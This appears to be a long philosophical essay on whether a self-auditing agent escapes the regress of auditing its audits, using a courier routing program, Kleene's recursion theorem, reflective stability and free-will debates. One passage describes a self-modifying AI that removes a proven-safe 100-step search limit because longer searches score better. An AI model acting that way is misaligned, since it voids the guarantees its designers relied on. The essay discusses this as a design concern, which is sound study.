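# Can an agent that audits its own decisions escape the regress of auditing its audits?

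## An agent that inspects and changes itself, and the four regresses it faces

A self-auditing agent keeps a record of its own decisions, examines the record, and changes how it decides based on what it finds. Examples are a person who goes through old bank statements and sets a new spending rule, and a program that reads its own error log and rewrites part of its code. The process that examines the record can have faults, and checking it takes a further process, which can have faults too. Philosophers call a series like this, in which each answer raises the same question again, a regress.

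For example, a courier company runs a program that chooses delivery routes. For each delivery, the program predicts how long every route will take and picks the one with the shortest predicted time. During the morning rush, it multiplies its standard time for main roads by a number called the rush-hour weight, which starts at 1.00. After each trip, the program logs its inputs, its prediction, its choice and the actual travel time.

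Every night another piece of code, the nightly auditor, reads the last 50 trips. It subtracts the predicted time from the actual time for each trip and takes the mean of these errors. If the mean error exceeds 5 minutes, it multiplies the rush-hour weight by 1.1. A second auditor tracks the first one's corrections. After three corrections that each leave the mean error above 5 minutes, the second auditor raises the factor from 1.1 to 1.3.

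In an audit, an agent examines a record of its own decisions to decide whether to keep or change the process behind them. Each process has a level in the order of inspection. The route chooser is at level 0, the nightly auditor is at level 1 and the second auditor is at level 2.

Now suppose a bridge closes. Of 50 trips a day, 25 run at midday and take 20 minutes longer than predicted. The other 25 run in the morning, on main roads with a standard time of 20 minutes, and arrive exactly as predicted. The mean error is 10 minutes, so the nightly auditor raises the rush-hour weight, which doesn't affect the midday predictions. After three corrections the weight is 1.33, and the morning vans arrive more than 6 minutes earlier than predicted. This lowers the mean error to 6.7 minutes, which is still too high. The second auditor then intervenes, and the next correction raises the weight to 1.73.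 The mean error falls to 2.7 minutes and the corrections stop. Both auditors have followed their rules, but the midday predictions are as bad as before and the morning predictions are now bad too.

A third auditor might catch this, but something would then have to audit the third. Engineers who build self-improving programs call this problem the infinite regress of meta-levels.

### Four questions in one

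"What audits the second auditor?" runs together four questions that have little to do with one another.

One regress is about causes. The nightly auditor raised the weight because the mean error was 10 minutes, the error was 10 minutes because a bridge had closed, and the auditor reacts to errors at all because a programmer wrote it that way. The courier program is deterministic, meaning that an earlier state and the inputs fix every later state, so rerunning it from the same weights and the same trips produces the same corrections. An audit is one more event in that chain. Anyone who hopes that self-inspection makes an agent free has to explain how adding a level of inspection could change this.

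Another regress concerns records. The log covers the trips, but it could also cover the nightly auditor's corrections, the logging of those corrections, and the logging of that. Can a record include its own making, or does the writing of the last entry always go unrecorded?

Another difficulty is that each audit takes computing time, and a third auditor may use more time than it saves. Working out whether it does also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work that out.

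The bridge case is mainly about trust, or why anyone, including the agent, should believe an auditor's verdict. A third auditor's approval helps only if that auditor is reliable. Self-trust is an agent's confidence that the conclusions its own methods reach, now or after it has changed itself, are correct. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this confidence hard to obtain for agents that accept only formal proof.

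Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The company may reasonably decide that a third auditor is not worth the cost and still not know whether the second one is right.

### When an endless series does harm

An infinite regress can be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines one as a series with a first member and no last, in which each member leads to the next. For example, every natural number is followed by a new one, so the series never ends, but we can know what 3 is without reaching the end.

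In the encyclopedia's example of a vicious regress, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Anne gains a bag of sugar although nobody in the line has lost one. Each borrower can explain where the sugar came from only by pointing to the next person. A regress is vicious if, as here, answering the first question requires completing the whole series, and harmless if it doesn't.

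Whether a regress is a problem depends largely on the question that started it. Ricki Bliss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, considers an endless chain of things in which each exists because of the next. The next thing in the chain explains why a particular thing exists, but no chain, however long, explains why anything exists at all. The same distinction applies to the courier program. The log and the auditor's rule completely explain why the weight went up on Tuesday night, so nobody needs the history of the bridge. But going back through earlier corrections will never explain why the program makes corrections at all.

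Trust looks more like the sugar, at least if the only reason to believe each auditor is the approval of the one above it. The philosopher Bob Hale calls an explanation transmissive if whatever does the explaining must have the feature itself and pass it on. The sugar case is transmissive because Breanna cannot lend sugar she does not have. Peter Klein denies that reasons for belief work this way. In his view, one claim can be a reason for another simply because it makes the other probable. The first claim still needs its own reason, but that reason is not part of what makes the first claim support the second.

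An auditor could have Klein's kind of support. If its corrections reduced the error on trips that weren't used to make them, that would count in its favour even if no higher auditor had approved it. It is less clear whether this ends the regress or only moves it, because somebody had to choose the test, and the corrections in the bridge case would have passed a test of mean error.

The encyclopedia lists three general responses to such a regress. Foundationalists stop at something they take as basic, as the company does if it simply sets the 5-minute standard. Coherentists let support run in a circle or through a whole system, as when two auditors check each other. Infinitists accept the endless chain. A computer cannot use the infinitist response if every audit in the chain has to run, because it has one night and a finite disk. Similarly, an endless series of past events troubles people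 more than an endless series of numbers because there is good evidence that past time is finite and no reason to think the numbers are.

A regress can be objectionably extravagant even if nothing rules it out. Nolan argues in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?* that regresses can be vicious for several different reasons, and that some which look vicious are objectionable only because they are extravagant. His example is the Earth resting on a turtle, which rests on another turtle. Two turtles are worse than one, and seven million are worse still. Adding auditors has a similar drawback, because each one adds code that could be wrong.

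### How a program can hold its own text

One apparent regress in self-inspection does not exist. To examine all of itself, a program seems to need a copy of its own source code. That copy would be part of the program, so it would have to contain a copy of itself, and so on without end.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this reasoning is mistaken. He gave the result only the last two lines of a section in a short note, as Moschovakis (2010) points out in *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem*.

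The trick is to use one piece of text twice. Consider the instruction: Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole instruction. A program can do the same with two parts. The first part is a command that stores a piece of text. The second part is a set of instructions that writes out the command that would store that text, then writes out the text itself. If the stored text is those same instructions, the output is the storing command followed by the instructions, which is the entire program. The program contains the instructions once as data and once as code to execute, and it doesn't need a third copy.

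Kleene's theorem is more general than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* states it for any computable procedure f that turns every program into some program. Number all programs in a list, and write φₙ for the function that program n computes. Then there is some n for which

φₙ(y) ≃ φ_f(n)(y) for every input y,

where ≃ means that both sides give the same result or that neither gives any. The procedure may change the program's text, but it leaves what the program computes as it was. The text itself need not survive. If f just moves one place down the list, no program keeps its number, yet some program computes the same function as its neighbour.

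A second form of the theorem applies directly to self-inspection. For any computation f(x, y) that works on a program x and an input y, there is a program n that computes f(n, y) when given y. A program can therefore carry out on its own code any analysis that a programmer can automate for other people's code. If the courier company wrote an auditor that takes source code and a log and returns a verdict, the theorem would supply a version that can also audit its own code, without needing a stack of auditors.

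An agent can have its own code without knowing what the code will do. No general procedure can even decide whether a program will halt when it receives its own number as input. The theorem also gives no reason to trust the agent's audits, because an auditor with a poor idea of what counts as an error will apply that idea to its own code.

### Fixed points and reflective stability

Kleene's result is also known as a fixed point theorem. A fixed point is a state that a process returns unchanged. In the theorem, the process transforms programs, and what the program computes stays the same. The courier program has simpler fixed points, because the nightly auditor leaves the rush-hour weight unchanged once the mean error is 5 minutes or less. The weight of 1.73 in the bridge case is one of these fixed points, and it is a bad weight. An audit that finds nothing to change is therefore weak evidence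 that the program is working well.

We can think of an agent that changes itself as building a successor, the agent that exists after the change. The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect. He contrasts this with reflective consistency, which requires only that the agent would approve of a successor like itself. A satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected value is good enough, is consistent but not stable. It will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer, an agent that always takes the best option, because the results would be good enough. An agent that values only paperclips is stable in its values, since successors with other values would make fewer paperclips.

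The paperclip case shows that a stable design can still be a bad one. Many different designs can also be stable. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes cases where an agent with one property wants to keep it and an agent with a different property wants to keep that one, so an agent's approval of its own design is no basis for choosing between them.

Stability still matters, because people may have relied on a feature that the agent has no reason to keep. *Why Reflective Stability is Important*, a short online essay, imagines an AI whose code searches through programs in a loop of 100 steps. Its designer has proved that 100 steps are too few for the search to find a malicious program that takes over the system. If longer searches give better results, an AI that can rewrite its code may well remove the limit, and the proof would then no longer apply.

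By this measure the courier program's factor of 1.1 is unstable, since the program itself replaces it after three failures. Its 5-minute standard never changes, but calling it reflectively stable would be an overstatement, because stability depends on what an agent would do if it had the choice, and no part of the program can choose a different standard.

### What changes when a system changes itself

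The factor and the standard are different kinds of thing, and a model by the researcher Florentin Koch gives the differences names. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, separates three components. Functional rules govern what the system does. Modification mechanisms change the rules. Evaluation criteria are the standards by which the system judges whether a change is an improvement. In his notation a rule R changes according to

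R(t+1) = M(R(t), N, W),

where M is the mechanism, N the criterion and W the state of the world. For the nightly auditor, R is the route-choosing rule with its rush-hour weight, M multiplies the weight by 1.1, N requires a mean error of at most 5 minutes, and W includes the day's trips.

Koch then sorts systems into four regimes according to the deepest component that changes.

| Regime | What changes | An illustration from Koch | In the courier program |
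|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | An automaton that follows a fixed table | The program chooses routes during the day |
| Local | A low-level rule | Training that adjusts a neural network's weights step by step | The nightly auditor multiplies the rush-hour weight by 1.1 |
| Structural | A control rule or a modification mechanism | A person in a card-sorting test who moves to a new sorting rule | The second auditor raises the factor to 1.3 |
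| Evaluative | The evaluation criterion | A patient who gives up the belief "worrying protects me", if that belief had served to judge other changes | Nothing yet; it would take a change to the 5-minute standard |

How a system is classified depends on where the observer draws its boundary. If the system is only the route chooser, the nightly auditor is external to it and modifies it from outside. If the system includes all the code, the same correction is self-modification, a change that an agent makes to its own rules, to its way of changing them or to its evaluation criterion. Koch insists that widening the boundary changes the object under discussion and gives the original part no new powers. The classification also depends on the period considered. The courier program is in the fixed regime over one morning but may reach the structural regime over a week.

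Koch's second dimension, besides depth, is whether a change is blind or reflexive. A change is blind if the system makes it without using any representation of what it is changing. It is reflexive if a representation of the rule, the mechanism or the relation between them helps to bring the change about. This dimension is independent of depth. A system can alter its deepest parts blindly, and it can hold an elaborate description of itself that has no effect on anything. The nightly auditor is close to blind, because it reads errors and multiplies a number without representing what the number is for. The second auditor has a small claim to be reflexive, because its count of failed corrections represents how the mechanism has been affecting its target, and the count triggers the change. But the auditor would need a much richer representation to detect that the rush-hour weight has no effect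 at midday.

Koch's model is a classification and involves no experiment, but he claims that whenever a system judges a change and reaches a definite result, some criteria stay fixed during the judgment. He calls this local evaluative closure. A criterion that stays fixed during one audit may be changed in a later one, while something else stays fixed. An audit can therefore finish without an endless series of other audits finishing first, but it always relies on something it doesn't examine. In the bridge case, that was the assumption that the mean error over 50 trips is a good measure of the predictions.

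## Whether inspecting its own decisions frees an agent from its causes

People who examine their own habits often feel freer for it. Someone who notices that she overspends when she is tired, and stops shopping in the evening, seems to have broken a pattern. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) thinks the capacity for such self-examination is distinctive of human minds. People can watch what goes on in their minds from a distance while also taking part in it, and can then approve or disapprove of what they notice.

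But her audit has causes too. Perhaps she looked at her spending because the bank sent a warning, and was bothered by what she saw because her parents had taught her to save. If those causes led to the audit, and the audit led to the new rule, it is hard to say at what point she became free of her causes.

### Many levels, one function

The courier program makes the difficulty exact. Let s stand for everything the program has stored at the end of a day: the rush-hour weight, the correction factor, the count of failed corrections and the log. Let x stand for the next day's deliveries and traffic. The route chooser turns s and x into a new stored state, with 50 more trips in the log. Call this function A₀. Each auditor also turns one stored state into another, the nightly auditor by a function A₁ and the second auditor by a function A₂. If the second auditor runs first each night, so that a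 new factor takes effect at once, the program gets from one day to the next by

F(s, x) = A₁(A₂(A₀(s, x))).

Each of the three functions gives exactly one result for any input, so F does too. Adding a third auditor applies one more function of the same kind, so the whole program is still a function. We can therefore redescribe a program with any number of levels as a single deterministic function with no levels.

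This composition argument still holds if an auditor can modify itself. Present auditors only adjust numbers, but suppose one could rewrite code, including its own. The code is then part of s, and F describes the machine that executes whatever code s contains, so rewriting the code changes s but not F.

Suppose the company runs the program for five nights after the bridge closes, starting from a weight of 1.00 and a factor of 1.1, and the vans keep to the same roads throughout. Because the program is deterministic, a second run with the same settings and trips produces exactly the same figures. The company then runs the same five days with both auditors switched off.

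| Night | Mean error with auditors (minutes) | Weight after the audit | Mean error without auditors (minutes) | Weight without auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.10 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1.21 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 1.33 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 1.73 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.73 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

In this case, the auditors made the predictions much worse. Without them, only the midday predictions are wrong, and predictions miss by an average of 10 minutes in either direction. With them, the morning predictions are also wrong, at 14.6 minutes too long, and the average miss rises to 17.3 minutes.

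Given the start and the trips, the program could only have ended at 1.73. People easily confuse this with the false claim that the weight would have ended there whatever the auditors did. An audit can result from earlier causes and still make the difference to the outcome.

### Why chance does not help

Perhaps determinism is the obstacle, and a little chance would give the agent some freedom. Suppose the company makes the second auditor in effect toss a coin on the fourth night, raising the factor to 1.3 for heads and 1.2 for tails. Two runs from the same start can now end differently. Heads gives a weight of 1.73, and tails gives 1.60, which brings the mean error down to 4.0 minutes, so the corrections stop there too.

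The program is no longer deterministic, but it has no more control over its weight than before. Nothing in the log or the rules favours 1.60 over 1.73, so only the coin toss explains why the company got one and not the other. However many auditors there are, the levels still reduce to a single function, F(s, x, r), where r is the result of the toss.

Libertarians about free will believe that people are free and that determinism is therefore false. In one of the best libertarian accounts, Robert Kane places the chance inside a struggle, such as a conflict between duty and desire, where the agent makes an effort of will whose outcome is partly undetermined. Whichever way she chooses, he argues, her own character, motives and efforts explain the choice, so it is more than a coin toss. Kane thinks people make themselves into who they are through such choices.

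In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) asks why an agent whose effort succeeds isn't merely lucky. Her existing character explains why she was torn and why she tried, but the outcome depends on chance, which she does not control either. Strawson adds that if responsibility required indeterminism, nobody could ever know whether anyone was responsible, because no observation could show determinism to be false.

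### The Basic Argument

Strawson himself concludes that true moral responsibility is impossible whether or not determinism holds. By "true" responsibility he means the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that some people deserve eternal torment and others eternal bliss. Understanding the idea doesn't require believing in heaven or hell, and he thinks many atheists believe in this kind of responsibility. His Basic Argument runs as follows.

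1. The actions in question are those that people perform for reasons, as opposed to reflexes and mindless habits.
2. What a person does for a reason depends on how she is, mentally speaking.
3. So, to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in certain respects.
4. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
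5. She can make such a choice only if she already has some principles of choice, P1, such as values, preferences and ideals.
6. So she must also be truly responsible for having P1.
7. For that, she must have chosen P1, consciously and for reasons.
8. To choose P1, she must already have had other principles, P2.
9. And so on. She would have to complete an infinite series of choices of principles.
10. Nobody can do that, so nobody is truly morally responsible for anything.

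This regress is vicious in the same way as the borrowed sugar example, because each choice can pass on only the responsibility it received from an earlier choice.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves in certain respects, though he suspects that North Americans exaggerate how much and that Europeans perhaps underestimate it. He calls conscious attempts to alter one's own character "S-procedures", a term that covers most of what an audit is for. A person engages in a particular S-procedure, in a particular way, because of features she already has. Some of those features may come from earlier S-procedures, but there was a first one, which resulted from heredity, upbringing and perhaps chance. The person who stopped shopping in the evening did change, but on Strawson's view she can't take ultimate credit for being someone who would.

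Strawson also considers a self, a sort of inner auditor, that stands apart from a person's character, reviews the desires and beliefs that the character supplies, and decides among them. He replies that this self must decide as it does because of the way it is, or partly by chance, and that it isn't responsible for either. Positing such a self adds a layer to the description of a decision but doesn't solve the problem. This is the composition argument applied to credit and blame.

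Strawson admits that the sense of freedom survives his argument. If you are about to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note and see someone collecting for Oxfam outside the shop, it seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you, even if you accept every step of the argument. He says that nearly all of his students found the argument convincing and that only two rejected it in fifteen years, but many professional philosophers have been less convinced.

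### Does responsibility require self-creation?

Most critics accept that nobody can create herself from nothing, but dispute the premise that responsibility for actions requires responsibility for the self behind them. Strawson supports this premise mainly by finding it in ordinary thought. Robert Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that ordinary thought is divided. If two people drive equally recklessly and one kills a pedestrian, we blame that driver more, although the pedestrian was there by luck. We praise a person who helps a beggar, even if someone who didn't help would have done so with the same good upbringing. Yet we also feel that nobody should get more praise or blame because of something outside her control. Since ordinary thought contains both ideas, appealing to it can't settle whether the premise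 is true.

Hartman reports a further point from Susan Hurley that seems to me to count for a lot in this dispute.

 If our intuitions conflict, the impossibility of self-creation might count against the self-creation premise and leave responsibility standing.

Hartman also thinks the premise is too demanding to be part of common sense. People believe that an agent is responsible only for what is within her control, but not that she must also control everything that affects what she is responsible for. That stronger requirement would mean she needs control over whether a meteorite destroys the Earth before she acts. Strawson's premise is weaker, since it concerns only the parts of her mind that explain the action, but Hartman argues that the everyday idea of control doesn't imply even this weaker premise.

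He instead describes responsibility as emerging gradually. Once a child acquires the relevant capacities, such as sensitivity to reasons, she is slightly responsible for her early actions. This first small amount of responsibility doesn't have to come from an earlier act. Her early actions help to form her character, so she becomes slightly responsible for that too, and eventually she crosses a threshold and is fully responsible.

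Hartman's last objection is that philosophers move too quickly from cases like JoJo's to the view that every unchosen trait undermines responsibility. In Susan Wolf's example, JoJo is the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up with his father as his model and later sends people to the torture chamber on a whim. Most of us hesitate to blame him fully. His upbringing damaged his ability to see what moral reasons require. But other unchosen traits, such as the ability to understand reasons at all, make responsible action possible. Nobody could have freely chosen to acquire that ability, because free choice depends on it.

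Strawson can still ask why the child's first slightly responsible act isn't a matter of luck. Hartman has to answer that it is, and that this kind of luck is harmless. In Bob Hale's vocabulary for regresses, Strawson treats responsibility as transmissive and Hartman denies that it is. Neither has a proof, although Hartman's gradual account fits how people treat growing children. It also fits work by David Faraci and David Shoemaker, which Hartman cites, suggesting that most people consider JoJo less blameworthy but not blameless.

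In *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, Griffin Klemick asks instead whether creating oneself would be worth anything. A self that chose all its values would have to begin without any. It would have no basis for preferring one option to another and no tendency to choose well, and a choice it made for no reason would hardly be a moral choice. An infinite past wouldn't help either, because someone who had always chosen her values in light of earlier ones might still be controlled by those earlier values at every step.

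Klemick offers a more modest kind of self-creation. He asks how many of the things you care about most became important without any contribution from your own actions, and his answer is none. People act on what they care about, and doing so makes them care more, so their actions shape their motives as much as the reverse. This describes well how audits can change a person over the years. It doesn't answer Strawson, because human lives are finite and anyone's sequence of motives and actions starts with things she did not choose. But it does weaken the thought that she lost something valuable by starting that way.

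### Would infinitely many levels of will help?

If every finite stack of auditors is deterministic, one might try an infinite stack. Hanaan and Radhakrishna (2015), in *The Concept of Free Will as an Infinite Metatheoretic Recursion*, make exactly this proposal. They begin with a model that goes back to William James, in which a choice has two stages. The physical stage leaves several options open, with probabilities P₀. Then the agent's will, a function λ₁ that encodes her desires and beliefs, selects one of them:

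x₀ = λ₁(P₀).

Alice's choice isn't random, because her will made it, and physics alone didn't fix it. But the two stages together are deterministic, since her will, λ₁, gives one result for any P₀. The proposed remedy is to let her choose her will as well. A deeper will, λ₂, selects λ₁ from a range of possible wills with probabilities P₁, so that λ₁ = λ₂(P₁). In the example, Alice's will inclines her to give Bob a gift. Behind that will is a trait of wanting to help him, and behind that trait is a wish for good things to happen to people she likes.

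Substituting each equation into the one before gives, after n levels,

x₀ = λₙ*(Pₙ₋₁, …, P₀),

where λₙ* is a single deterministic function that combines all the wills. Hanaan and Radhakrishna conclude that adding levels only postpones the problem. So far this is the composition argument, and it is correct. They then infer that a free agent must have infinitely many levels, so that no level is ever the last and each will is open to selection by a deeper one.

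The inference fails, because an endless chain of wills need not determine what Alice does. Suppose each of her wills simply adopts the preference of the next one down. The wills could then all favour the gift or all oppose it, and the rule doesn't determine which, however far down we go. Something else has to select one of the two chains. Hanaan and Radhakrishna supply it when they write the choice as starting from a will "at infinity", λ∞, which acts on a "transfinite preference" P∞. But λ∞ is then a top level, and we can ask what fixed it just as we could for λ₁.

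The physical claims are also very strong. Free choice would require infinitely many steps, probably uncountably many, in a finite time. It would take place in a region of the brain where ordinary physical laws are briefly suspended. In the paper's preprint, Hashim and Srikanth (2015) accept that this might involve departures from the conservation of energy. They offer no data, but they propose an experiment that would compare casual choices with deliberate ones and look for a shift in the probabilities. They concede that focusing might itself cause the shift. A deterministic brain that works differently when it concentrates would produce the same result.

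### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Compatibilists hold that a person can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. They contrast free action with action under certain constraints, such as threats, obsessions, kleptomaniac impulses and commands given under hypnosis. On one prominent version of the view, a free agent is able to respond to reasons. R. Jay Wallace, whom Hartman discusses, calls this ability "reflective self-control" and divides it into the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to regulate behaviour by those reasons.

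One way to test for this ability is to change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes too. The courier program partly passes, because it raises the weight only when the mean error is too large. But suppose the closed bridge had delayed the morning vans by 20 minutes and left the midday ones alone. The mean error would again have been 10.0 minutes on the first night, then 9.0, 7.9, 6.7 and 2.7, and the weight would again have reached 1.73. This time the corrections would have been roughly right, cutting the morning error from 20 minutes to 5.4. The nightly auditor therefore makes the same corrections in a case where they help and in one where they do harm.

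An auditor that calculated separate means for morning and midday would respond differently in the two cases. It would be just as deterministic as the present auditor, but the program would have better control over its predictions. Such control therefore comes in degrees, and an agent can gain it by auditing itself well, without changing whether its actions have causes.

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Peter Strawson shows that determinism matters little to how people actually excuse one another. We may stop blaming someone who has an insane delusion, or whose conduct makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, but never because the conduct was determined in a sense that might apply to all conduct. We also don't think that children become responsible by moving from a part of life where determinism holds to one where it doesn't.

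His remarks on psychoanalysis come closest to self-auditing. We naturally say that a successful analysis restores the patient's freedom. He argues this means that her behaviour, which once made sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, now makes sense in terms of conscious ones. If the neurotic behaviour was unfree merely because it had causes, the treatment could not have freed her, since her new behaviour may have causes in the same sense.

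Galen Strawson grants that people can have compatibilist responsibility but denies that it is enough. He argues that if someone acts as she does because of how she is, and isn't ultimately responsible for how she is, then punishing her can never be just in the deepest sense. He observes that many compatibilists agree but consider that sense of justice not worth discussing, since it couldn't apply to anything real. He discusses it because he thinks it is what most people mean by justice. The compatibilist notion of responsibility is more useful for an audit, because an agent examining a record of its decisions is trying to find out whether it responded to the right things when it made them. It can do that without knowing whether anyone deserves ultimate credit for the decisions.

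### Desires about desires

People also want reflection to make their actions their own, and responsiveness leaves this out. Harry Frankfurt gave the most influential account of this. He had already argued that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. In his examples, as the philosopher P. S. Greenspan describes them, someone acts for his own reasons, but other causes, unknown to him, would have produced the same result. It still seems right to hold him responsible.

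Frankfurt's 1971 theory rests on levels of desire. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, sets it out in detail. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. The most important kind is a second-order volition, a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves a person to act. On this account, a person's will is free when she can have the will she wants.

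Three drug addicts illustrate the theory. The unwilling addict wants the drug, but she wants to act on her desire to stay clean. When she takes the drug, she can say that a force other than her own moved her. The willing addict wants the drug and is glad that the desire moves him. Frankfurt holds that this addict takes the drug of his own free will, although his will isn't free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. The third addict is a wanton, Frankfurt's term for an agent with no second-order volitions. According to course notes from Pomona College, a wanton can have conflicting desires but has no preference about which of them moves him to act.

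The theory gives self-inspection a real role. Without a second level, the unwilling addict could not side against her craving, and her complaint about it would make no sense. The theory is also compatible with determinism, since a chain of causes could produce her second-order volition as easily as her craving.

### Where the levels stop

In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked what makes second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire to act on, special. A person might find herself with one just as she finds herself with a craving, and be a wanton about it, not caring whether it prevails. If it needs the approval of a third-order desire, then the third needs the approval of a fourth. Frankfurt had written that a person can end the series by identifying herself decisively with a desire, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher levels. *Frankfurt on Identification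 and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) quotes Watson as calling it "arbitrary" to simply refuse to go higher.

Watson suggested that second-order desires are irrelevant, and that what matters is whether people act on what they value. But as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* notes, he later acknowledged that someone may freely do something because it is fun or thrilling, even if she doesn't consider it best.

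In his 1988 reply, Frankfurt compares making a commitment with checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures and checks the answer could go on checking her checks for the rest of her life. If she has no remaining doubt, she can adopt the answer without reservation, because she expects any further accurate check to agree. Her commitment then covers all the further checks she could make, though she doesn't have to make them. Stopping is not arbitrary when neither conflict nor doubt remains.

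That seems to answer Watson's charge of arbitrariness, since the person checking her sum has a reason to stop. But she could still be wrong. If she believes that seven eights are 54, she may repeat the sum and get the same wrong total each time. Her confidence rests on the assumption that further checks would be accurate, and the checks she has made can't establish that. Rostbøll takes another objection from Michael Bratman. In this version, a person makes a desire fully her own by deciding in its favour, but people can decide things without realising it, and can fail to identify with their own decisions. Watson's question about second-order volitions therefore applies to decisions too.

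By 1992 Frankfurt had changed his approach. He now held that a person is wholehearted if her higher-order desires don't conflict, and that she identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it. Satisfaction is a state of her whole mind in which she has no tendency to change how things are, not a further desire, belief or decision. The regress doesn't start, because she doesn't have to do anything to be satisfied and so a higher level has nothing to approve.

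Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction stops the regress, but Rostbøll argues that the drawback is too great. A wanton has no interest in which desire moves him, and a satisfied person has no interest in making changes, so from the outside they look much alike. Frankfurt saw the danger and required the lack of interest to be reflective, meaning that it must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of her own condition. But to evaluate her condition she has to take some attitude to it, and Frankfurt had said that satisfaction requires no attitude. He had also written in 1988 that he couldn't see how to account for reflection without a hierarchy of levels. If satisfaction includes an evaluation, Watson can raise the regress again about that evaluation, and if it doesn't, a wanton can count as satisfied.

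Peeters adds that depression, boredom and resignation can all leave a person with no inclination to change. These are strange examples of being in charge of oneself. Even wholeheartedness may not be worth aiming at, since Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues from cases in which conflicting desires contribute to a person's wellbeing. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, however, objects that critics have often looked for moral foundations in Frankfurt's theory and missed its aim, which was to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about. If that was the aim, the comparison with the wanton damages the theory even more.

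The courier program is also satisfied in this sense at its bad fixed point of 1.73. A standard of judgment that approves itself raises a similar worry.

Rostbøll proposes asking how the person came to be satisfied. He borrows a set of conditions from Richard Double, including self-knowledge, a willingness to examine one's desires critically, and the power to act on the result. These let us ask whether the willing addict knows that he would have given in to the craving anyway, and whether he came to approve of it only because he couldn't resist it. If he is deceiving himself, the agreement between his levels of desire is another effect of the drug.

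These questions suggest a way to distinguish the satisfied person from the wanton without adding another level. The satisfied person has no present interest in changing, but she would acquire one if she learned that her desire was harming her children, and the wanton would not. She can be disposed to reconsider without carrying out even one audit, so she doesn't need an infinite series of them. This answer is incomplete, because an addiction or an upbringing like JoJo's can damage the disposition too. But it locates the difference in how the agent would respond to reasons, which we can investigate without finding a highest level.

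### Which kinds of escape remain

An agent can free itself from its starting point only to a limited extent. If the courier company had initially set the rush-hour weight to 1.60, the mean error after the bridge closed would be 4.0 minutes, the nightly auditor would do nothing, and the weight would stay at 1.60. When the weight starts at 1.00, it ends at 1.73. The programmer's first guess therefore still affects the outcome after all the audits.

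A different nightly auditor could look only at the morning trips and divide their actual time by the standard time. Those trips take 20 minutes and the standard is also 20, so this auditor would set the weight to 1.00 whether it started at 1.00 or 1.60. After one night, nobody could tell from the predictions which number the programmer had chosen. The program would still be deterministic, but its weight would depend on the traffic instead of the programmer's initial guess.

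Something like this may happen when a person examines a prejudice she grew up with and adopts the view that the evidence supports. Her upbringing no longer explains which view she holds, in the sense that the same examination would have led her to that view even if she had been raised differently. She has escaped a particular cause, as have the addict who recovers and the patient whose analysis succeeds. Such escapes are compatible with the composition argument.

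An audit never frees an agent from all its causes at once. The new auditor removes the influence of the starting weight only because it follows a rule for comparing times, which the programmer also chose. A later audit could replace that rule, but Koch's local evaluative closure implies that it would rely on some other unexamined criterion. Even a fully deterministic agent may be unable to foresee its own decisions, though that inability can feel like freedom from causes.

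## Whether an agent can record or predict its own deliberation completely

An audit needs a record, and a complete record of the courier program's deliberation would have to include the work of writing that record. Predicting a decision raises a similar problem, because the prediction may change what the agent decides.

### What it costs to log the logging

Suppose a program deliberates for T steps, and logging costs r steps for each step logged. Logging the deliberation takes rT steps, logging that takes r²T more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

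T + rT + r²T + r³T + … = T/(1 − r).

With T = 1,000 and r = 0.2, the program spends 1,000 steps on deliberation, 200 on logging it, 40 on logging the logging, then 8, 1.6, and so on. The total is 1,250 steps, so logging everything, including the logging itself, takes only a quarter as many steps as the deliberation. With r = 0.9, the total is 10,000. When r is 1, logging 1,000 steps creates another 1,000 steps to log, and the program never gets back to choosing routes. If r is above 1, each round of logging is longer than the one before.

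No program can take 1.6 steps, but the calculation also works in whole numbers. Suppose each entry takes one step to write and covers five steps: the four before it and its own writing. A deliberation of 1,000 steps then needs 250 entries, which again makes 1,250 steps in total. The last entry is recorded too, because it covers itself. The program knows in advance what each entry has to record about itself, so it can include that part as it writes.

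All this assumes that a single entry describing five steps takes little work to write. A full description of a step often takes more work than the step itself, which would put r above 1.

### Storing less and replaying the rest

A deterministic program can avoid most of this work by storing only its starting state and inputs and recomputing the rest when needed. To reconstruct the five nights after the bridge closed, the company needs the code, the starting settings and the data on 250 trips. Rerunning the program reproduces every mean error and correction, including the jump to 1.73, even if nobody logged them. If the second auditor tosses a coin, the company must also store the result, or the random seed, the number from which a program generates its apparently random choices.

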